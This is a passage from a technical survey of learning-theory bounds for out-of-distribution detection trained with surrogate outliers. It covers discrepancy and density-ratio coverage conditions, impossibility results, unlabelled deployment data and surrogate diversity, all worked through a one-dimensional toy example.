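Even very small networks can represent both detectors. One uses the score |x − 2.5|, which a network can compute with two rectified linear units (units that output the larger of zero and a weighted input), and accepts x if the score is above 0.5. It accepts all ID data and flags all surrogate outliers, but in effect it recognizes only the surrogates, so it misses all of T3 and T4. The other uses the score 2.5 − x with a threshold of 1, fits the training data just as well, and catches T3. So a bound that covers every network that fits the training data is vacuous for T3.

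Gradient descent may, however, favour simple solutions among the networks that fit, and a theorem about this preference could replace a restriction on the class. The theorem would have to show that training on the ID data and A produces only networks that flag B. If the algorithm returns h₁ or h₀ depending on the random initial weights, a bound for all its possible outputs again has to be at least T(B).

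Even a complete description of the training algorithm would not be enough to bound the test miss rate. Once training has produced a detector with acceptance region G, its test miss rate is T(G), which can be anything up to 1 depending on where T places its mass. The algorithm's bias can replace the restriction on the class, but an assumption about T is still necessary.

Rosenfeld and Garg show the benefit of bounding the error of one trained network instead of a whole class. The target error of a classifier h exactly equals its source error plus a difference, which is the rate at which h disagrees with the true labelling on the target minus the same rate on the source. The true labelling on the target is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on unlabelled target inputs. They then assume that the critic's difference is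 at least as large as that of the true labelling. The critic's difference thus serves as an estimate of the worst case among reasonably simple labellings.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods (which make source and target features look alike), the bound held in every case when the critic used the network's internal features, and it differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. When the critic used only the output scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and the average gap was 15 points. The most accurate of the earlier estimators in the comparison was off by 6.7 points on average, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. For domain-adversarial networks, the bound based on output scores held in 75% of cases. They had expected this drop because such training suppresses the differences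 that the critic is meant to detect.

So non-vacuous bounds exist for real networks under distribution shift. They depend on unlabelled target data, the critic assumption, and how good the critic is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the bound may come out too low if the critic's training does not find the largest difference.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

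Unlabelled target data alone do not solve the problem in general, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved. Their learner receives m labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs, and can use them in any way. They consider three assumptions:

- covariate shift, which means that a given input has the same label probabilities under both distributions;
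- a small discrepancy between the two input distributions, measured by pairs of classifiers in H;
- a small joint error λ.

A small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough for learning, but the theorems show that neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

**A small discrepancy is necessary.** Suppose that on some set of inputs, the regions where classifiers in H output 1 are nested, as they are for thresholds, and that there are more than two such regions. Then for every ε > 0 there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution with the following property. For every learner and all m and n, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε, but the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

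**A small joint error is necessary.** Suppose the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, for example finite when there are infinitely many inputs. Then the same conclusion holds if the discrepancy, instead of λ, is assumed to be at most ε.

The proof of the second theorem uses points that alternate on a line. Let the target be uniform on 1,000 points and the source uniform on another 1,000, with one source point after each target point. Any two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and the numbers of source and target points in an interval differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is only 0.001. Every source point is labelled 0. The target points may be all labelled 0 or all labelled 1, and both labellings satisfy covariate shift because no point belongs to both distributions. The learner receives the same data either way, so it cannot tell whether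 λ is 0, as in the first case, or 0.999, as in the second. Whatever classifier it returns, its target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

For the first theorem, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues place the target in a small interval that contains a fraction ε of the source probability. Labels in this interval barely affect the source error, so some threshold does well on both distributions under either labelling of the target. They also use this construction to show that reweighting, which gives more weight to source inputs that resemble the target, can fail. Under one labelling, reweighting brings the target error close to 0 while ordinary training has an error close to 1, and under the other labelling the two errors are reversed.

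Unlike in this setting, the developer in outlier exposure has no target sample from which to estimate the discrepancy, and the label of every test outlier is fixed. The proofs above depend on two labellings of the same target inputs, but a test outlier cannot have the label "ID", so the theorems do not carry over directly to the miss rate. In outlier exposure, the ambiguity is about where the outliers are, because the training data are the same whether T is T3 or T4.

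Unlabelled target data also allow a learner to refuse to give a guarantee. In testable learning with distribution shift, the framework that Stavropoulos extends, the learner must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, but it may reject otherwise. If it accepts, the standard guarantee limits the test error to λ plus the best training error plus a small ε. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that regression, where the labels are numbers, still requires some assumption on the test labels, because a very large label could occur with very small probability and the learner would have to accept without any evidence of it. In outlier exposure, the learner has no test inputs to check before deployment, so it has no basis for rejecting.

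### What unlabelled deployment data change

After deployment, the developer can collect the inputs that the system receives. If a fraction π of them are outliers from T, then

share of inputs accepted = (1 − π) · (1 − false alarm rate) + π · (test miss rate).

We can measure the accepted share and the false alarm rate. If we also know π, we can compute the trained detector's miss rate without knowing any distance between A and T. For example, if the false alarm rate is 5% and the detector accepts 87.5% of inputs, the miss rate is zero when π is about 7.9%, 20% when π is 10%, and 80% when π is 50%. With unlabelled data, the developer therefore needs to know only π instead of the whole distribution T, and could estimate π by inspecting a random sample of inputs.

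The same data can also improve the detector. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, propose a method called SAL ("Separate And Learn"), which extracts likely outliers from the unlabelled mixture and trains on them:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID data, and compute the average gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which the ID data would change the weights.
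2. For each unlabelled input, compute the gradient using the classifier's predicted label, and subtract the average ID gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall (the top singular vector), and score each input by its squared length along this direction.
4. Treat inputs with scores above a threshold c as candidate outliers. The developer can set c so that, for instance, 95% of ID inputs score below it.
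5. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates.

The guarantee concerns the detector's average loss on ID data plus its average loss on test outliers. With probability at least 0.89, this sum is at most the lowest value that any detector in the class achieves, plus three kinds of error:

- 3.5Lδ/(1 − δ), where L is the largest possible loss and δ is the main part of the bound on the share of outliers that the filter overlooks;
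- 9(1 − π)LβR\*/(π(1 − δ)c), where R\* is the lowest achievable ID loss and β limits how quickly the loss gradient changes with the weights;
- sampling terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/√m for n labelled ID inputs and m unlabelled inputs.

No term compares A with T, because the candidates come from the mixture that contains T. Du and colleagues assume that the mixture differs from the ID data by a discrepancy ζ, with (1 − η)²ζ² > 8βR\* for some η between 0 and 1. A larger discrepancy helps because it makes outliers easier to extract. If ζ is at least 2.011√(8βR\*) + 1.011√π, then δ is zero. The developer has samples from both the mixture and the ID distribution, so they can check this condition on data, unlike an assumption about the distance from A to T.

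The theorem does not give a useful number for a large network. Its sampling terms grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and it requires at least on the order of as many samples as parameters. With a million parameters and 25,000 labelled images, the square root of their ratio is 6.3, before any constants.

The experiments are more encouraging. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88% over five test sets, compared with 7.80% for WOODS, an earlier method for unlabelled mixtures, and 18.89% for outlier exposure trained on the same mixtures. With Textures as the outliers, SAL's filter missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID inputs. At these rates and π = 0.1, about a third of the candidates would be ID inputs, yet FPR95 on Textures was only 5.73%.

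In each of these comparisons, the mixture contained outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. For example, a detector tested on street-number photographs was trained on unlabelled street-number photographs. This matches the theorem's assumption, but the results do not measure transfer to a different outlier distribution. If the outliers change after the developer has collected the mixture, the old ones become surrogates and the shift term returns to the bound.

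### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

Some impossibility results in learning theory disappear if the required sample size may depend on the unknown distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri study whether this happens in OOD detection when the learner sees only ID samples. OOD detection is uniformly learnable for a family of pairs of ID and outlier distributions if one sample size, fixed by the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough for every pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops eventually and reaches the same accuracy, but may need more samples for some pairs.

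| Assumption about ID data and outliers | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Their supports do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID or outlier density satisfies a known smoothness condition | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
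| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | Not in general in two or more dimensions | Not in general in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | Not in general, even with a known maximum diameter |

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its samples can fall. The smoothness condition (Hölder continuity) limits how much the density can change over short distances.

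Three of the five rows therefore become positive without a limit on the size of the ID support. For example, when the supports are more than τ apart, the learner can accept every point within τ of an ID sample and flag the rest. It never misses an outlier, however few samples it has. It can test its false alarm rate on fresh ID inputs and keep drawing samples until the rate is low enough. The number of samples needed depends on how spread out the ID data are, so fixing the sample size in advance requires a limit on the diameter of the ID support.

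When disjoint supports are the only assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility result holds even for non-uniform learning. Their proof uses a problem in which each correct detector accepts all of [0, 1] except one point, and any finite sample leaves infinitely many distribution pairs possible. They also show no learner can guarantee an expected overall error below π(1 − π) for every pair with disjoint supports. At π = 0.1 this is 9%, barely better than the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything.

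The two-detectors argument holds for any number of samples. The positive results are consistent with it because they rely on assumptions that determine how the learner treats regions without training data. In the toy example, if we know that outliers are more than 0.5 away from the ID data, the learner accepts only points in [−0.5, 1.5] and catches T1 to T4 without any surrogate outliers.

This knowledge is useful for outlier exposure only if training produces a detector that flags everything far from the ID data, and the usual objective does not require that. The learner for well-separated supports does flag everything far from the ID data, but it can need a very large ID sample. If the ID data are uniform on a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.5 around one sample covers at most about one 40-millionth of the cube. Getting the false alarm rate down to 5% means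 covering 95% of the cube, which would take more than 38 million ID samples.

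## Coverage by support and density ratio

Two detectors can fit the training data equally well and still differ on test outliers if some region contains test outliers but no surrogates. Coverage conditions rule out such regions by assuming that the surrogate distribution A puts enough probability wherever the test outlier distribution T does. These conditions don't depend on the hypothesis class, so a bound based on them holds for every detector, including a neural network of any size.

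### Three coverage conditions

Each of these conditions implies the ones before it:

- **Overlapping supports.** Some region has positive probability under both A and T.
- **Absolute continuity.** Every region with zero probability under A also has zero probability under T.
- **Bounded density ratio.** The ratio r(x), which is the density of T at x divided by the density of A at x, never exceeds a constant B.

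In the toy example, the surrogate outliers A are uniform on [2, 3]. T1, on [2, 2.5], meets all three conditions with B = 2, because its density is 2 where A's is 1. T2, on [2.5, 3.5], meets only the first, because half of its outliers lie where A has none. T3, on [3, 4], and T4, on [−2, −1], meet none.

Absolute continuity rules out test outliers in regions that the surrogates never reach, but it gives no finite-sample rate by itself. For a fixed pair of distributions, it ensures that the test miss rate goes to zero as the surrogate miss rate does, but this can happen arbitrarily slowly. Suppose we change A so that one surrogate outlier in a million comes from [−2, −1]. T4 is now absolutely continuous with respect to A, but a sample of 100,000 surrogates has a 90% chance of containing no point from that interval. In that case, the detector that flags everything above 1.5 still looks perfect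 but misses all of T4. A larger sample would probably reveal the problem, but for any sample size fixed in advance, we could make surrogates from that interval rarer still. The density ratio here is a million, which shows how much data the developer would need.

### From the density ratio to the miss rate

Let G be the acceptance region of a detector. If r is at most B everywhere, then

T(G) = ∫ over G of r(x) dA(x) ≤ B · A(G).

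The test miss rate is at most B times the surrogate miss rate. More surrogate data can help because the shift multiplies the surrogate miss rate, whereas in a discrepancy bound it adds a fixed amount. If a detector fixed in advance misses none of m new surrogate outliers, then with 95% confidence its surrogate miss rate is at most about 3/m and its test miss rate is at most about 3B/m. If B = 2, a thousand surrogates with no misses guarantee a test miss rate of at most about 0.6% at that confidence, but if B = 1,000,000, guaranteeing at most 10% takes about 30 million.

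A partial version allows some test outliers to lie where the ratio is larger than B, or where A has no density at all, in which case we count the ratio as infinite. We simply assume that the detector misses all of them:

T(G) ≤ B · A(G) + T(r > B).

With a surrogate miss rate of 1%, the test miss rate is at most 2% for T1. For T2 we can take B = 1, but half of its outliers are uncovered, so the bound is 1% + 50% = 51%. A detector that accepts [0, 1], [2.5, 2.51] and everything above 3 reaches this bound, missing 1% of the surrogates and 51% of T2. A threshold detector with the same surrogate miss rate misses none of T2, but coverage alone does not guarantee this. The bound is vacuous for T3 and T4.

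Choosing B involves a trade-off when the ratio has no upper limit. Let T have density 1/(2√(x − 2)) on [2, 3], which grows without limit near 2. With a surrogate miss rate of 1%, B = 7 gives a bound of 7% + 7.1% = 14.1%, which is close to the best this formula can do. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses a "weight ratio" that compares whole events instead of points, and only those with a test probability of at least ε. Applied to the acceptance region, it shows that the test miss rate is at most the larger of ε and the weight ratio times the surrogate miss rate. The weight ratio in this example is 1/ε, so ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 10%, and a detector that accepts everything up to 2.01 has exactly this test miss rate.

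If we knew r, we could do better than any of these bounds by weighting each surrogate outlier by r(x). When A covers T, the weighted surrogate miss rate equals the test miss rate. But we need to know T to compute the weights or to check a value of B.

### Absolute continuity with a perfect detector in the class

Fang and colleagues, whose first theorem bounds the difference between two risks by a discrepancy, remove this difference in their second theorem. They need only absolute continuity, without a limit on the density ratio, but they make a strong assumption about the hypothesis class. The premises are:

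1. The ID data are the same in training and testing, and a given input has the same label in both.
2. T is absolutely continuous with respect to A.
3. The loss is zero only for a correct prediction.
4. The class contains a detector h̃ that separates ID inputs from outliers without error across the whole input space.
5. For every classifier h in the class, the class also contains the classifier that flags whatever h̃ flags and otherwise gives the same answer as h.

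Let R_A and R_T be the overall risks when outliers come from A and T, respectively, with the same outlier weight, strictly between 0 and 1, in both. By the theorem, the two risks have the same minimum, and every classifier that minimizes R_A also minimizes R_T.

The proof first combines the classifier that has the lowest ID risk with h̃, as in premise 5. This leaves the ID risk unchanged and removes all errors on outliers, so the minimum of either overall risk consists of ID risk alone. Any minimizer of R_A must therefore have zero loss on surrogate outliers, which means that A gives its acceptance region zero probability. By absolute continuity, T also gives this region zero probability, so the minimizer misses no test outliers.

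Fang and colleagues call premises 4 and 5 together realization for unknown classes. Without them, the theorem's conclusion can fail even when absolute continuity holds. In the toy example, let 99% of the surrogates be uniform on [2, 3] and 1% uniform on [−2, −1], and let the test outliers be T4. Suppose the class consists of the detectors that accept everything up to a threshold and those that accept everything from a threshold upwards. The best detectors on the training distribution accept everything up to some point between 1 and 2. They raise no false alarms and miss only 1% of surrogates, but they miss all of T4. The detector that accepts everything from −0.5 upwards is also in the class and handles T4 perfectly, but no detector in the class flags both sides. The class of intervals meets both premises, since it contains [0, 1] and the overlap of two intervals is again an interval, if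 we count the empty set as one. With this class, every minimizer of R_A catches T4.

Premise 4 is demanding for images. It fails if the same picture could come from either a known class or an unknown one. It also requires a detector that is right about every possible input, including inputs that neither A nor T would produce. Fang and colleagues list what happens without this assumption as an open problem.

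### A uniform auxiliary distribution

Fang and colleagues then construct surrogate outliers that cover as much of the space as possible. They start with an auxiliary distribution U, for example a uniform one, whose support includes the ID data. Let w(x) be the density of the ID data divided by the density of U. The ideal construction gives the same weight, β, to every point where w is zero, which is where there are no ID data. If U is uniform, the surrogate outliers are then uniform over that region.

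The developer doesn't know w but can estimate it from n ID inputs and m draws from U. Each draw gets an outlier weight of 1 if its estimated w is below a cutoff τ and 0 if it is above 2τ, and the weight falls gradually in between. Training minimizes the loss on ID data plus the weighted outlier loss on the draws from U.

When m ≥ n, the error in the estimated risk shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, apart from a term proportional to the share of U where ID data are present but rare (0 < w ≤ 2τ). This term arises because the method may treat rare ID inputs as outliers. A smaller τ reduces this term but increases the rest of the bound, which contains a factor β/τ.

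This guarantee has two problems. First, the theorem assumes that w belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a Gaussian kernel, a space of very smooth functions. Any function in this space that is zero on a region of positive volume is zero everywhere, but the construction needs w to be zero on the outlier region and positive on the ID data, so these premises cannot all hold exactly. Second, Fang and colleagues state the rate for the true risk as well as the auxiliary one, but their second theorem transfers only exact minimizers, while training on a finite sample returns a detector with a small positive surrogate miss rate. Absolute continuity does not limit how much larger its test miss rate can be. A density ratio bounded by B would limit the test miss rate to at most B times the surrogate miss rate.

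In an easy case, a two-dimensional dataset with uniform test outliers, the error stayed between 0.5/√n and 8/√n, which is consistent with the rate. With MNIST digits as ID data, the method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged over the ten digits and the unknown class) was 0.953 on random noise, compared with 0.859 for the best earlier method. On handwritten letters it was 0.825, compared with 0.850. Uniform surrogates seem to help most when the test outliers have no structure, although the method spreads the surrogates over a network's features instead of pixels.

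### Uniform surrogates in anomaly detection

Using a broad distribution as a universal surrogate is an older idea than outlier exposure. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, draw artificial anomalies from a known reference distribution μ and train a classifier to separate them from normal data. Let h be the density of the normal data relative to μ, and let c be a chosen level. If errors on normal data have weight 1/(1 + c) and errors on artificial anomalies have weight c/(1 + c), the best classifier accepts exactly the points where h exceeds c.

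They prove that a support vector machine trained in this way approaches the best classifier as the sample grows, whatever the density h. They measure error as the probability, under μ, of the region where the detector disagrees with the ideal one. We again need the density ratio to bound the miss rate under T. If the density of T relative to μ is at most B, the test miss rate is at most T(h > c) plus B times that error. The first term is the probability of outliers that even the ideal detector accepts because they fall where normal data are common.

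Steinwart and colleagues state that μ and the level are part of the definition of an anomaly, and that the user has to choose them. They also warn that artificial samples from other, heuristic schemes may lead to poor learning. Their experiments used uniform distributions in only 10 and 12 dimensions. One experiment used 16 months of traffic from a working computer and measured the volume of the accepted region, without testing on any real intrusions.

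More recently, *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a neural network trained to separate normal data from uniform synthetic anomalies. Its excess classification error shrinks like n^(−s(q+1)/(d+s(q+2))), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, d is the number of dimensions, s measures the smoothness of the normal density, and q is larger when fewer points are hard to classify. This is the best possible rate under the paper's assumptions. If s = q = 1, halving the error multiplies the number of samples needed by about 90 in 10 dimensions, and by 2⁶¹ (about 2.3 billion billion) in 119 dimensions, the number of features in the network traffic dataset NSL-KDD.

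This guarantee also covers only errors on normal data and on samples from μ, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real anomalies probably do not follow μ. On two of the four attack types in NSL-KDD, accuracy fell as they added training data. The network gave synthetic anomalies very low scores but put many real attacks on the normal side of the threshold, possibly because it had learned to recognize realistic data. Once they set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, accuracy again improved with more data.

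*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mixes known anomalies with uniformly distributed ones. In its example, a detector trained on healthy patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure may classify a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as normal, for the same reason that the toy detector misses T4. If a share 1 − v of the surrogates is uniform, the surrogate density relative to the uniform distribution is at least 1 − v everywhere. For test outliers whose density on this scale is at most M, the ratio of test to surrogate density is therefore at most M/(1 − v).

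The table applies this to the toy example and shows the highest possible test miss rate when the surrogate miss rate is 1%. The "broad" surrogates are uniform on the part of [−2, 4] outside the ID range [0, 1], so their density is 0.2.

| Test outliers | Surrogates on [2, 3] | Broad surrogates | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, on [2, 2.5] | 2% | 10% | 3.3% |
| T2, on [2.5, 3.5] | 51% | 5% | 10% |
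| T3, on [3, 4] | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| T4, on [−2, −1] | 100% | 5% | 10% |

In one dimension, broad surrogates therefore make all four bounds informative. Mixing keeps most of the original surrogates' advantage on T1 but doubles the limit for the other three.

Experiments also support mixing known anomalies with uniform ones. Lau and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test data. On NSL-KDD, a classifier trained with only known anomalies scored 0.345 on denial-of-service attacks it had not seen, worse than the 0.431 of random guessing. Adding uniform anomalies raised the score to 0.793. Across five datasets, adding them improved results on 19 of 24 unknown anomaly types.

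However, coverage cannot explain this improvement. Adding one synthetic anomaly per thousand real training inputs raised the denial-of-service score to 0.744, and so few points cannot fill a 119-dimensional space. They more likely changed how the network extrapolates, which a bound based on coverage does not account for.

### The price of dimension

Let the surrogates be uniform on a d-dimensional cube, and let the test outliers be uniform on a smaller cube inside it with half the side length. The smaller cube has 2^−d of the larger cube's volume, so the density ratio is B = 2^d.

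| Dimensions | Example | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toy example | 2 |
| 12 | Traffic data of Steinwart and colleagues | 4,096 |
| 119 | NSL-KDD | about 7 × 10³⁵ |
| 3,072 | CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours) | about 10⁹²⁵ |

For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the surrogate miss rate would have to be below 10⁻⁹²⁵ for the bound to exclude anything, and no sample could establish a rate that low. The partial version doesn't help, because the ratio is the same for all test outliers. Even if the side length is reduced by only 1% instead of half, B is still about 26 trillion.

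B is even larger for structured test outliers. If all test outliers fall in some set S, then B is at least 1/A(S), since 1 = T(S) ≤ B · A(S). Handwritten digits, for example, are greyscale, so the three colour values at each pixel are equal. With 256 possible values per colour, only about one in 10⁴⁹³² of all possible CIFAR-sized images is greyscale, so B is at least about 10⁴⁹³² when A is uniform over these images. Absolute continuity holds because A gives every image a positive probability, but it has no practical value when B is this large.

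Developers of outlier exposure use photographs as surrogates instead of random-pixel images, nearly all of which would be noise. This loses the guarantee of coverage, because nobody knows the density of a photo collection at a given image. Another option is to generate surrogates for the regions that matter most. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) tests this in a synthetic setting where the boundary region around the ID data is known. Its generator covers more of this region on average than competing generators, but coverage of the worst-covered part remains low. The bound with B depends on that part, so high average coverage helps only through the partial version of the bound.

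### Coverage in a feature space

A detector usually decides from features φ(x) computed by a network, not directly from pixels, so it treats two inputs with the same features the same way. The density-ratio proof therefore applies to the distributions of the features. The ratio at a given feature value is the average of r over the surrogate outliers that share this value, so if A covers T in pixel space, the largest feature ratio is no larger than the largest pixel ratio. It can be much smaller, and it may be finite even when the largest pixel ratio is infinite.

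Suppose the feature in the toy example is the distance from the centre of the ID data, φ(x) = |x − 0.5|. The surrogates on [2, 3] and the T4 outliers on [−2, −1] then both have features between 1.5 and 2.5. Their feature distributions are identical, so B = 1, and any detector based on this feature misses the same share of both. T4 is therefore perfectly covered in the feature space, although it has no coverage in the input space. T3 remains completely uncovered, since its features lie between 2.5 and 3.5 and those of the surrogates end at 2.5.

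The choice of feature can also make detection impossible. With φ(x) = |x + 0.5|, the ID data on [0, 1] and the outliers of T4 both have features distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Any detector based on this feature accepts the same share of each, so with a false alarm rate of 5% it misses 95% of T4. The surrogates have features between 2.5 and 3.5, so the detector can flag all of them, and the developer could not discover the failure on T4 from the training data.

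If the surrogates cover the test outliers in feature space, a high surrogate miss rate warns of failure on the test outliers. Since T(G) ≤ B · A(G), a test miss rate of 95% with B = 10 implies a surrogate miss rate of at least 9.5%, which is easy to notice. The dangerous features merge test outliers with ID data but keep the surrogates separate. Training can produce such features because it rewards a network only for separating the known classes from each other and from the surrogates.

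With uniform surrogates, B still grows rapidly with dimension when the inputs are learned features. Lau and colleagues use 1,024 features for images and 384 for texts. For test outliers in a cube with half the side length of the surrogates' cube, B would be about 10³⁰⁸ for images and 10¹¹⁶ for texts. Useful coverage would need far fewer relevant features, and they would have to be relevant to the test outliers too. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the features that distinguish ID data from outliers vary across outlier datasets.

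## Diversity of the surrogate outliers

A developer cannot measure the density ratio between test and surrogate outliers, but can choose how many kinds of surrogate outliers to collect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, by Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), gives a theoretical argument for collecting more kinds. They sort outliers into semantic groups, such as pictures of chairs or pictures of digits. One surrogate set is more diverse than another if it contains all of the other's groups and at least one more.

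This definition ranks two sets by diversity only when one contains the other, so it cannot rank 1,000 species of animals against a small collection of textures, digits and buildings.

### The two theorems

Let P be the training mixture of ID data and surrogate outliers, and Q the test mixture of ID data and test outliers, with densities p and q. In the set-up of Yao and colleagues, the test outliers include every kind the detector might meet, and the surrogates are a subset of these. A detector is ideal for a mixture if no detector in the hypothesis class H has a lower error on it. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of a detector h is at most the sum of

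- the empirical error, which is the error of h on the M training samples;
- the reducible error, which is the integral of |q(x) − p(x)| over the inputs where h disagrees with a detector g that is ideal for P;
- the shift error, which is the largest share of Q on which any detector ideal for P disagrees with one ideal for Q;
- the Rademacher complexity of H;
- a sampling term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2M));
- a constant β, which is four times the lowest error that any detector in H achieves on Q.

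The derivation is simple if H contains a detector f that makes no errors on any input, so that β is 0.

1. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h disagrees with g there or g is wrong. So the test error of h is at most Q(h ≠ g) + Q(g ≠ f), and the last part is at most the shift error.
2. Moving from Q to P changes the probability of the region where h and g disagree by at most the reducible error. So Q(h ≠ g) is at most P(h ≠ g) plus the reducible error.
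3. Since g makes no errors on P, P(h ≠ g) is the training error of h under P. The empirical error, the complexity and the sampling term bound it.

By Theorem 2, the upper bound for a more diverse surrogate set is no larger than the bound for a less diverse one. A detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one, so adding groups can only remove candidates from the supremum in the shift error. In the toy example, the detector that accepts everything up to 1.5 is ideal for the training mixture when the surrogates lie on [2, 3], but not after we add surrogates on [−2, −1]. The ordering of the bounds also requires that the empirical and reducible errors do not grow when the developer adds groups, which depends on training.

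Theorem 2 orders only the bounds, so a detector with the smaller bound can still have the larger error, because the other detector may do much better than its own bound. In the toy example, the threshold detector catches all of T2 and T3, although a bound that covers every possible detector is 0.5 or 1 for them.

### How rich the hypothesis class has to be

Both theorems rely on the claim that a detector that is ideal for a set of outliers is also ideal for any subset of it, such as the surrogates. This is false for some hypothesis classes. Suppose H contains only detectors that accept everything up to a threshold and detectors that accept everything from a threshold upwards. Let 10% of the test outliers be on [−2, −1] and 90% on [2, 3]. With surrogates only on [2, 3], the best training detectors accept everything up to some point between 1 and 2, and they miss 10% of the test outliers. If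 the surrogates also include the group on [−2, −1], and it makes up 90% of them, the best training detectors accept everything from about −0.5 upwards. The more diverse surrogates therefore raise the share of test outliers missed from 10% to 90%.

Yao and colleagues exclude such cases by appealing to universal approximation, the ability of large neural networks to approximate almost any function. They use a theorem from *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu and colleagues, 2017), which states that networks of rectified linear units only n + 4 units wide can approximate any integrable function of n-dimensional inputs as closely as desired, given enough layers.

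This guarantee is too weak for the argument in two ways. It provides approximations, while the shift error concerns exact minimizers, which may not exist. It also measures the approximation error by volume (the L1 distance), and a set with almost no volume, such as the greyscale images, can contain all the test outliers. A network could therefore be very close to the perfect detector in L1 distance and still accept every greyscale image.

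A class this rich also makes the complexity term too large to be useful. Lu and colleagues build their networks from blocks, each of which approximates a function that is 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With enough blocks, a network can put a tiny box around every training input and give each one any label, so the class fits random labels perfectly at every sample size. With outputs of 1 and −1, its Rademacher complexity is therefore 1, and the bound is vacuous however much data the developer collects. The construction is also far from anything in use, since a single block for CIFAR images, which have 3,072 dimensions, has 12,289 layers.

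Limiting the size of the network makes the VC dimension finite but not small. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the largest VC dimension of networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. For a million weights and 20 layers, both expressions are in the hundreds of millions before constants. The lower bound holds only for some architectures of a given size, but ordinary networks are similarly flexible in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) observes that many of them fit random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity should be about 1, which gives only a trivial bound. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that computing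 the exact Rademacher complexity is infeasible for state-of-the-art models.

We can repair the argument by replacing universal approximation with the assumption that H contains a perfect detector, as Fang and colleagues do in their theorem on absolute continuity. Every detector that is ideal for a mixture then makes no errors on the mixture or any of its components. The class can have a fixed size, so the complexity term eventually shrinks as the sample grows. This assumption is strong, but unlike universal approximation, it does not conflict with the rest of the bound.

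### What the shift error measures

Even after this repair, test outliers that the surrogates leave uncovered can cause shift error. Let U be the region where test outliers fall but neither ID data nor surrogates do. A rich enough class contains a detector that accepts all of U and is right everywhere else. Training cannot rule this detector out because no training data falls in U, so it counts as ideal for P. The shift error is therefore at least πT(U), where π is the share of outliers in the test mixture. If the surrogates cover the remaining test outliers in the sense of absolute continuity, no ideal training detector can do worse, and the shift error is exactly πT(U).

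For a rich class, then, diversity helps the bound only by reducing the uncovered mass. Adding a group reduces the shift error by π times the share of test outliers that the group newly covers. Groups that never occur after deployment do not reduce it, however many are added. The shift error can be lower for a smaller class, as it is for T3 with thresholds, but Yao and colleagues argue for a class with as few restrictions as possible.

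Surrogates can also cover a region too thinly. The shift error drops to zero once a region has any surrogates, because it is defined using only detectors with no training errors. A trained detector usually makes a few, and their effect appears in the reducible error. If h is wrong throughout a region with 0.01% of the training probability and 10% of the test probability, the reducible error is at least 9.99%, and it may be hard to reduce in practice.

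Adding groups can make this worse for the groups already present. The next table compares surrogates on [2, 3] with a more diverse set, split equally between [2, 3] and [−2, −1]. It gives the uncovered share of test outliers, which is the shift error divided by π, and the highest possible test miss rate when the surrogate miss rate is 1%. The original set-up requires the test distribution to contain all the surrogates. None of the four test distributions does, but the derivation also works if we use the perfect detector for comparison.

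| Test outliers | Uncovered, original set | Uncovered, diverse set | Highest miss rate, original set | Highest miss rate, diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, on [2, 2.5] | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| T2, on [2.5, 3.5] | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| T3, on [3, 4] | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| T4, on [−2, −1] | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

The added group makes a very large difference for T4 and none for T3. For T1 it doubles the limit, because halving the density of the surrogates on [2, 3] doubles the density ratio. This increase matters little here, but the limit rises more when a fixed number of surrogates has to cover many groups. Suppose 100,000 surrogates are spread evenly over ten groups, and all test outliers come from one group, with the same distribution as its surrogates. The density ratio is 10, and if a detector fixed in advance misses none of the surrogates, its test miss rate is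 at most about 0.03% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 groups and the same total, the limit is about 3%. Collecting more surrogates as groups are added avoids this increase.

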